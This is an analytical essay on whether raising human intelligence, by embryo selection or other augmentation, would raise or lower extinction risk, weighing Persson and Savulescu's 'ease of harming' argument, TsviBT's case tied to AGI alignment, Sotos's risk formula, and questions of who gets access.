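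The longest-running study of gifted children gives the optimists some support. From 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman followed about 1,500 Californians, most of whom had scored 135 or more on IQ tests as children. On average they grew up healthy, successful and well adjusted. But Terman relied on teachers to nominate many of them, and teachers tend to overlook difficult pupils. The children also grew up as a tiny minority among ordinary people, so the study doesn't show what a large and self-aware cohort would be like.

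### Persson, Savulescu and the ease of harming

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement without moral improvement makes mass destruction more likely. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, restated the argument and defended it against critics. Its main steps are these:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to benefit people to the same extent.
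2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would accelerate, makes it possible for ever smaller groups to harm millions.
3. In a huge population, some people will want to do so unless humanity becomes morally better.
4. So faster progress is in one respect for the worse until effective means of moral enhancement exist.

They support the first step with everyday examples. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. A life is like a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. They call the most extreme harm Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No act could do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

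TsviBT starts from almost the same premise as Persson and Savulescu but reaches the opposite conclusion. He infers that good outcomes need more intelligence than bad ones, while they infer that more intelligence puts more people in a position to do irreparable harm. Which inference is right depends on what prevents the harm now. If plenty of people could already cause a catastrophe but don't want to, extra intelligence adds little danger and improves the defences. But it makes a catastrophe more likely if some people want to cause one and lack only the skill, because it gives them that skill.

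A calculation using the bell curve and invented inputs illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, that doing so takes an IQ of at least 145, and that the wish is unrelated to ability. About 11 people today would have both the wish and the ability. That number would rise to about 31 if everyone gained 5 IQ points, and to about 1,300 if everyone gained 30. The number of able defenders would grow in the same proportion, but after a 30-point gain they would have to make each attempt about 117 times less likely to succeed to keep the risk the same. Real attacks also require money, equipment and helpers, but a shortage of skill has probably saved lives before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates and tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without harming anyone, and its nerve-gas attack on the subway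 two years later killed far fewer people than the cult intended.

In her 2010 reply, *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of enhancement. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. She answers that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for those facing disease, disability or crop failure. She adds that any biological method of moral enhancement, the remedy they propose, would itself require a great deal of new science, so slowing science would delay it.

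Fenton mainly argues that declining to enhance people could also lead to extinction. Her example is climate change, which she thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve in time without enhanced scientists, economists and politicians. That example now looks weak, because the cost of electricity from new solar farms has fallen by about 90% since 2010 without anyone being enhanced, and few climate scientists expect warming to cause outright extinction. Her argument still applies to an engineered pandemic or AGI. Persson and Savulescu replied that even a slight risk of catastrophe deserves special weight, but that doesn't settle the matter if both enhancing people and declining to do so carry such a risk.

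The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Persson and Savulescu say they never recommended halting cognitive enhancement. They say it might be necessary for finding moral enhancement quickly enough, and they ask why people can't pursue both. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, nevertheless argue that putting moral enhancement first would hold back moral enhancement too. Other critics deny that the two kinds can be neatly separated. John Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, holds that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that thinking well already requires certain moral goods.

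TsviBT puts the same fear in terms of wisdom. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control would be a disaster, and augmentation aimed at IQ might do something similar to humanity. One reader considered this the strongest argument against augmentation, and pointed out that nobody has a test of wisdom, which would be needed to collect the genetic data for raising it. TsviBT replied that good ideas and some extra intelligence could together make people wiser. In an earlier essay, he treats judgement as a hard cognitive task that, like others, would benefit from more brainpower.

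### Evidence on intelligence and conduct

Harris and TsviBT would be right to worry less if higher intelligence reliably made people behave better. Within the ordinary range of intelligence, it seems to improve behavior modestly.

The best evidence on cooperation comes from experiments with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can take advantage of each other now or build trust and earn more over time. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped university students by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play among themselves. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more, provided that the game was likely to continue long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. Garett Jones found a similar pattern in 2008 when he compared experiments at different American universities. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 percentage points more often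 for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT admissions test. However, these players cooperated for their own profit, and a well-organised group can use the same skill to build a weapon.

Patience is less strongly related to intelligence. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait for a larger reward. If the relation were causal and held at higher levels of intelligence, a gain of 30 IQ points would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for patience to about the 68th.

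In a 2012 study of about 700,000 Swedish men, Thomas Frisell and colleagues found that those with lower intelligence scores at age 18 were more likely to have a conviction for violent crime. The relation was only about half as strong between full brothers, so family background explains a good part of it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) report in *Cognitive Enhancement* that longer education lowers the risk of crime and substance abuse, but schooling changes much else besides intelligence.

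These studies provide little evidence about people with IQs of 145 or above. The Swedish figures come mainly from men near the average, and the experiments used ordinary students. The criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people whose average IQ was about 149, many of them from a high-IQ society, and found that they admitted to at least as much lawbreaking as a comparison group. People who join such societies and answer questions about their crimes are an unusual sample, so the survey doesn't prove that the benefit disappears at very high IQs, but it does mean that the Swedish trend can't be assumed to continue there.

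There is good evidence that extra ability keeps adding to technical achievement at high levels, but almost none that it keeps adding to restraint. A long-running American study has followed children who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at about 13, and those in the top quarter of that group later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. The philosopher Søren Holm complained, in a passage that Bostrom and Ord quote, that there was little empirical evidence that greater intelligence would lead to more prudent decisions, and his complaint still holds for the high range of ability.

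Individual cases point both ways. John von Neumann, whom advocates of augmentation often take as their model of genius, helped design the atomic bomb and later favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the same project, left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

Even a strong average effect of intelligence on behavior might not be enough to answer Persson and Savulescu's worry. In the example with 11 potential destroyers, a 30-point IQ gain would have to make the wish to destroy 117 times rarer to keep their number the same. No study of cooperation, patience or crime has found an effect close to that large.

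### How much depends on alignment being hard

TsviBT's assumption that alignment is extremely hard supports arguments on both sides. If alignment were easier, developers could learn from early mistakes instead of having to succeed on the first attempt. There would be less need for people smarter than anyone alive today, and smarter developers would have less reason to refuse to build AGI. But the main arguments that augmentation raises the risk would also weaken, because building AGI sooner is a disaster only if it is likely to be misaligned.

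| Difficulty of alignment | Likely effect of wide augmentation on the risk from AGI |
|---|---|
| Present researchers will solve it in time | Small, since the risk is already low |
| Only much abler people could solve it in time | Large reduction, if enough of them work on it before AGI arrives |
| Nobody could solve it in time | Higher risk, unless abler people stop AGI instead |

The case for augmentation is therefore strongest in the middle row, where the problem is too hard for today's best researchers but not for people two or three standard deviations beyond them. Nobody knows how wide that range of difficulty is. TsviBT would add that augmentation could still help in the bottom row, because abler people might recognise that they could not solve the problem and help to keep a ban in place. That depends on their judgement and values, where the evidence is thinnest.

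Other arguments don't depend on alignment. Even if AI were easy to control, institutions could fail to adapt to smarter people, and a small malevolent group could still use a pathogen. Smarter scientists could also produce vaccines faster or detect an outbreak sooner. Someone who expects present researchers to solve alignment should therefore judge augmentation mainly by whether it would help people who want to start a pandemic more than those trying to stop one.

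## How the breadth of access changes the risk of extinction

In weighing the case for and against augmentation, TsviBT assumed that anyone who wants it can have it. The total risk depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it. Limiting augmentation to the rich, or to people a government picks, would reduce the number of people with dangerous abilities, but those people may be more likely to misuse them and harder to stop.

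### How many people could cause a catastrophe

In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", an individual or a small group can easily cause mass destruction. Any large enough population includes some people who would do so, whether from ideological hatred or simply a wish to destroy. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls this fraction of people the "apocalyptic residual".

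Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this worry into a formula. If *E* people or groups are able to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, then

**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)ᴱ**

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people are capable of causing extinction and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year. The risk is then 0.1% a year, and civilisation has even odds of lasting about 700 years. With 100,000 capable people, the risk is about 9.5% a year, and civilisation has even odds of lasting about seven years. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, defences would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. General access to strong augmentation could increase the number of capable people by this much, since a 30-point gain for everyone would multiply the number of people above IQ 145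 by about 117.

Sotos counted scientists to estimate roughly how many people might one day be able to end civilisation. About 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifespan would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), compared with 251 years if only 2,755 people or groups were capable. These figures are not forecasts. Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms today, and nobody is known to have a method that would end civilisation. His formula also counts the end of technical civilisation, which some people would probably survive.

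Under the formula, every capable person has the same small chance of causing the catastrophe each year. That fits accidents and sudden breakdowns, which Sotos includes in *P* along with malice, better than it fits a settled intention. If one person in a million is determined to destroy civilisation, a group of 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of including such a person. The catastrophe would come soon if the group did include one, and otherwise not until someone new acquired the skill. A gatekeeper might in principle detect a settled intention, but not an accident that has yet to happen.

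### What would let defence keep pace

A hundredfold improvement is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the effects of separate defences multiply. If companies that sell custom DNA refused 90% of dangerous orders, and other measures stopped 90% of the remaining attempts, only 1% of all attempts would succeed. But this assumes that the defences fail independently, and an intelligent attacker would look for a way around both.

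Greater intelligence would speed up some parts of a defence much more than others. Sotos points out that unless people already have a vaccine, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and develop and test a remedy. Factories may then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide in time. Brilliant scientists could shorten the design work, but manufacturing, delivery and government decisions would take nearly as long as before. Measures that work against almost any airborne disease, such as better air filtration and stocks of respirators, avoid much of this delay if someone has paid for them in advance.

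The order of events therefore matters. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of missile defences, whose effects would depend heavily on whether a country built them before or after its rivals had many missiles. Nielsen also warns that there might be no defence against some cheap and simple methods of mass destruction, so the only protection would be not to discover them. He notes that people hope intelligence augmentation will help against superintelligent AI, but that it could also create new risks of misuse.

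Slow diffusion would give defenders more time. If the number of capable people rose a hundredfold over 40 years, as it might with a genetic method, each person's chance of success would have to fall by about 11% a year to keep the risk constant. If an adult treatment had the same effect in ten years, the chance would have to fall by 37% a year.

Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe. The astronomer Ćirković proposes deradicalisation, along with mapping possible technologies to identify dangerous ones in advance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Whoever ran a system able to watch 100,000 very clever people would have enormous power, so wide access to augmentation could create pressure to concentrate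 political control.

### Who would have the extra talent

The number of exceptional people depends on how many people use a method and on who they are. The table uses a gain of 7 IQ points, the gain Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos. The last column assumes that the number of capable people, 1,000 in the illustration, rises in proportion to the number of people with IQs above 145, and that defence does not improve.

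| Who gains 7 points | Change in the number above IQ 145 | Users' share of that number | Illustrative risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | none | 0.10% |
| A random 1% | up 3% | 4% | 0.10% |
| 1% who would otherwise average 115 | up 30% | 36% | 0.13% |
| Everyone | up 320% | all | 0.42% |

The third row is probably closest to access by wealth, because the children of well-paid professionals already tend to score above average. In a group that averages 115 with the usual spread, about 2.3% of people exceed 145 without augmentation, compared with 0.13% of the whole population. A gain of 7 points would raise the group's share to 6.3%. Narrow uptake would therefore require a hundredth as many treatments as universal uptake and produce about a tenth as many additional people above 145.

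It also concentrates that talent. The same 1% of people would make up 17% of those above 145 without augmentation and 36% with it. If they gained 45 points instead of 7, the number of people above 145 would grow about sevenfold, and the 1% would make up 88% of them. That might be enough for a project that needs a few thousand exceptional researchers, but nearly everyone able to understand or check the researchers' work would belong to the same small group.

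On these numbers, universal access adds about 0.3 percentage points more risk a year than access for the favoured 1%. Narrow access would be safer only if its other effects added less risk than that. They could easily add more, because a few people with a high chance of causing disaster can be more dangerous than many people with a tiny chance. Sotos estimates that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could start a civilisation-ending nuclear war. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the risk would be 2% a year, nearly five times the table's figure for universal access.

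### A small group with a lead

TsviBT prefers wide access mainly because it helps the majority restrain a dangerous minority. This works best for dangers that the majority can see and has time to stop. For example, enhanced voters and officials might be much better at regulating a large AI company. They would have less advantage over one person working quietly in a laboratory, who has to succeed only once. The argument also depends on the majority gaining ability at the same time as the minority, but even a free genetic programme would begin with a small enhanced cohort in an unenhanced society.

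If the group's members made the same mistakes, as TsviBT fears, they could end up concentrated in AGI research, and a public too impressed by their intelligence might let them continue. Variety matters because a group judges better when its members make different mistakes. If 11 people each judge a danger correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 92% of the time. The vote of 11 cleverer people who are each right 80% of the time but all make the same mistakes is right only 80% of the time.

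A further danger of access by wealth is that nobody vets the buyers. Their motives would presumably vary as much as other people's, and they would also have money. Sotos counts someone as capable only if they can both make a weapon and deliver it widely enough, and wealth helps with each. But buyers would be scattered among many firms and countries, so they would find it harder to seize power together than a group that a single government had selected and trained.

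The best evidence on how concentration affects institutions is about income. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2023) argues that inequality in rich countries could raise existential risk. Its main concern is elite capture, in which a wealthy minority shapes laws and institutions to serve its own interests. It also cites research linking inequality to lower trust, which makes it harder to provide public goods such as pandemic preparation, and to political polarisation, which makes conflict more likely. One study found that, among countries with similar incomes, the more equal ones had fewer deaths from natural disasters.

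Much of this evidence is correlational. For example, polarisation in the US House of Representatives has correlated with income inequality at up to 0.95 over some periods, but any two trends that rise together for decades will correlate strongly. Schmidt and Juijn call their case somewhat speculative, and applying it to intelligence adds another uncertain step.

Schmidt and Juijn also consider whether an enlightened elite might protect the future better than a democracy would, since wealthy donors already fund much of the research on existential risk and richer people may be more patient. They answer that caring about investment returns over decades is very different from caring about people in the far future, and that donors can give money away without controlling the state. If a society trusted an elite to be wise and was wrong, it might no longer be able to remove that elite.

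People without access to enhancement might persecute the enhanced. TsviBT suggests that they could also lose faith in their own future and in their ability to influence the enhanced, and so stop pressing for limits on AGI. That would not cause extinction directly, but it would weaken the public pressure that his argument for wide access relies on.

### Races between states

A country that enhanced all its citizens without sharing the method abroad would have general access at home but would look like a privileged group to its rivals. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* quotes a warning that once one country starts, others will immediately try to keep pace, as they did in the nuclear arms race, which produced more than 30,000 warheads. The passage calls for global standards to prevent this.

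A genetic race could be less stable than a nuclear one because it would be harder to monitor. Satellites can count missile silos, but an outside observer can't tell which children came from selected embryos or how much they gained. Governments might therefore act on rumours. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out to favour the United States. The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* already refers to China's "demonstrated willingness to experiment with genetically enhancing its population". That goes well beyond the public evidence, since no state programme is known and a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui for his gene-edited babies.

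A government that discovered a rival's programme ten years late could not catch up by copying it, since its own children would reach adulthood ten years after the rival's, so it would have reason to look for something faster. TsviBT suggests that regimes might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival was enhancing its people and refusing to share the method. A race in augmentation could then raise the risk from AI before any enhanced child had grown up. He adds that a regime willing to defy international pressure over augmentation would probably defy limits on AGI as well, and that a regime that forced people to use augmentation might also force them into AGI research.

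Sharing the method would remove much of the motive for such a race, but a state that wanted augmentation for military advantage would be the least willing to share it. The danger is small for now, because an advantage of a few IQ points in twenty years is worth little to a government that expects AGI much sooner. States that want an intellectual advantage have more reason to spend on AI.

### Giving it first to trusted people

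If the danger comes from what Gordon and Ragonese call a morally corrupt minority, an obvious answer is to enhance only people outside it. In the illustration with 100,000 capable people, a screen that kept out 99% of the dangerous ones would bring the risk back down to about 0.1% a year. The screen could be very strict, because turning away many harmless applicants would barely reduce safety. A few thousand careful, public-spirited researchers might then provide much of the benefit at little risk.

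No known test of character is that good. Governments already vet people who work with dangerous pathogens. The FBI concluded that one of them, the US Army scientist Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. People also change, and sudden power may change them more than most things do. Armed forces that guard nuclear weapons vet their staff but still require two people to act together, which suggests that they do not rely on character alone.

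Selecting for character also makes little sense for embryos, because a gatekeeper could examine only the parents, and children resemble their parents weakly in personality. The proposal therefore suits treatments for adults, but none with large effects exists.

Someone would also have to choose who becomes more intelligent. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) raises a similar problem for plans to improve people's morals biologically: if people are as flawed as the plans assume, flawed people will write the rules. The same would be true of whoever chooses who gets augmented, and a government would be tempted to treat loyalty as good character. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that a technology for shaping people's dispositions could leave them unfree because it gives someone else power over them, and that it is much more likely to be used for bad purposes than good ones.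 A gatekeeper for augmentation would not control anyone's thoughts, but could still demand obedience in return for access.

TsviBT thinks restricting access would be wrong as well as impractical. He sees a strong moral reason to share an effective method, and thinks withholding one would justifiably cause so much conflict that, in many circumstances, its inventors would have little control over who got it. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes without state regulation, with certain exceptions. Such a right would rule out most selection of recipients by character. It would not produce general access on its own, because it would not help poor couples pay for the method.

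TsviBT's claim about feasibility is stronger for some methods than others. Embryo scores are software that companies can send across borders and many clinics could use. A surgical implant, or a drug that only one factory could make, would be easier to withhold, at least for some years. TsviBT accepts that an inventor need not share a method immediately, and an early trial has to limit its numbers anyway. His view is therefore compatible with restricting a method to a small group of volunteers for a short period, but not with a permanent gatekeeper.

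### When equality and survival call for different policies

If everyone below an IQ of 85 gained 15 points, none of them would pass 100, so the number of people above 145 would not change. Measures that raise the lowest scores, such as iodised salt and lead removal, can therefore reduce inequality without giving anyone the rare skills that a catastrophe might require. If Schmidt and Juijn are right about trust and institutions, they would also make a society slightly safer.

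For stronger methods, governments can reconcile the two aims by restricting access to pathogens, custom DNA and very large computing clusters while leaving access to augmentation open, because an attacker needs materials as well as intelligence. These restrictions work less well against ideas that someone can develop on an ordinary computer, which is why TsviBT worries so much about unregulated research on AGI.

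The aims of equal access and lower extinction risk conflict when lack of skill is the main barrier to a disaster. A subsidy that brought strong augmentation to everyone in ten years would greatly increase equality, but it could also increase the number of people able to cause a disaster faster than defences improved. The aims also conflict if AGI is close, alignment is very hard, and a treatment for adults appears. Giving the first doses to alignment researchers would then be unfair to nearly everyone else, but it could be the best use of those doses.

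Greater equality could raise the risk of extinction less directly, by speeding up economic growth. This is the only mechanism Schmidt and Juijn examine that might have that effect. They think it slightly more likely than not that greater equality speeds up growth in rich countries. Faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, but it also pays for safety and may make countries more cooperative, and they can't say which effect is larger.

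MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that even if humanity survives either way, people can greatly affect the far future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. A small enhanced class might prevent every catastrophe and rule indefinitely, which would count as a success if extinction were the only concern.

The advantage of starting with narrow access is that a government can widen access later but can't take intelligence back once people have it. It could begin with a few hundred volunteers, wait for defences to improve, and then open the programme to everyone. But the enhanced group would gain influence during the wait, and its members might decide that nobody else was ready. The plan would need a fixed date for wider access, and people outside the group would need enough power to enforce it.
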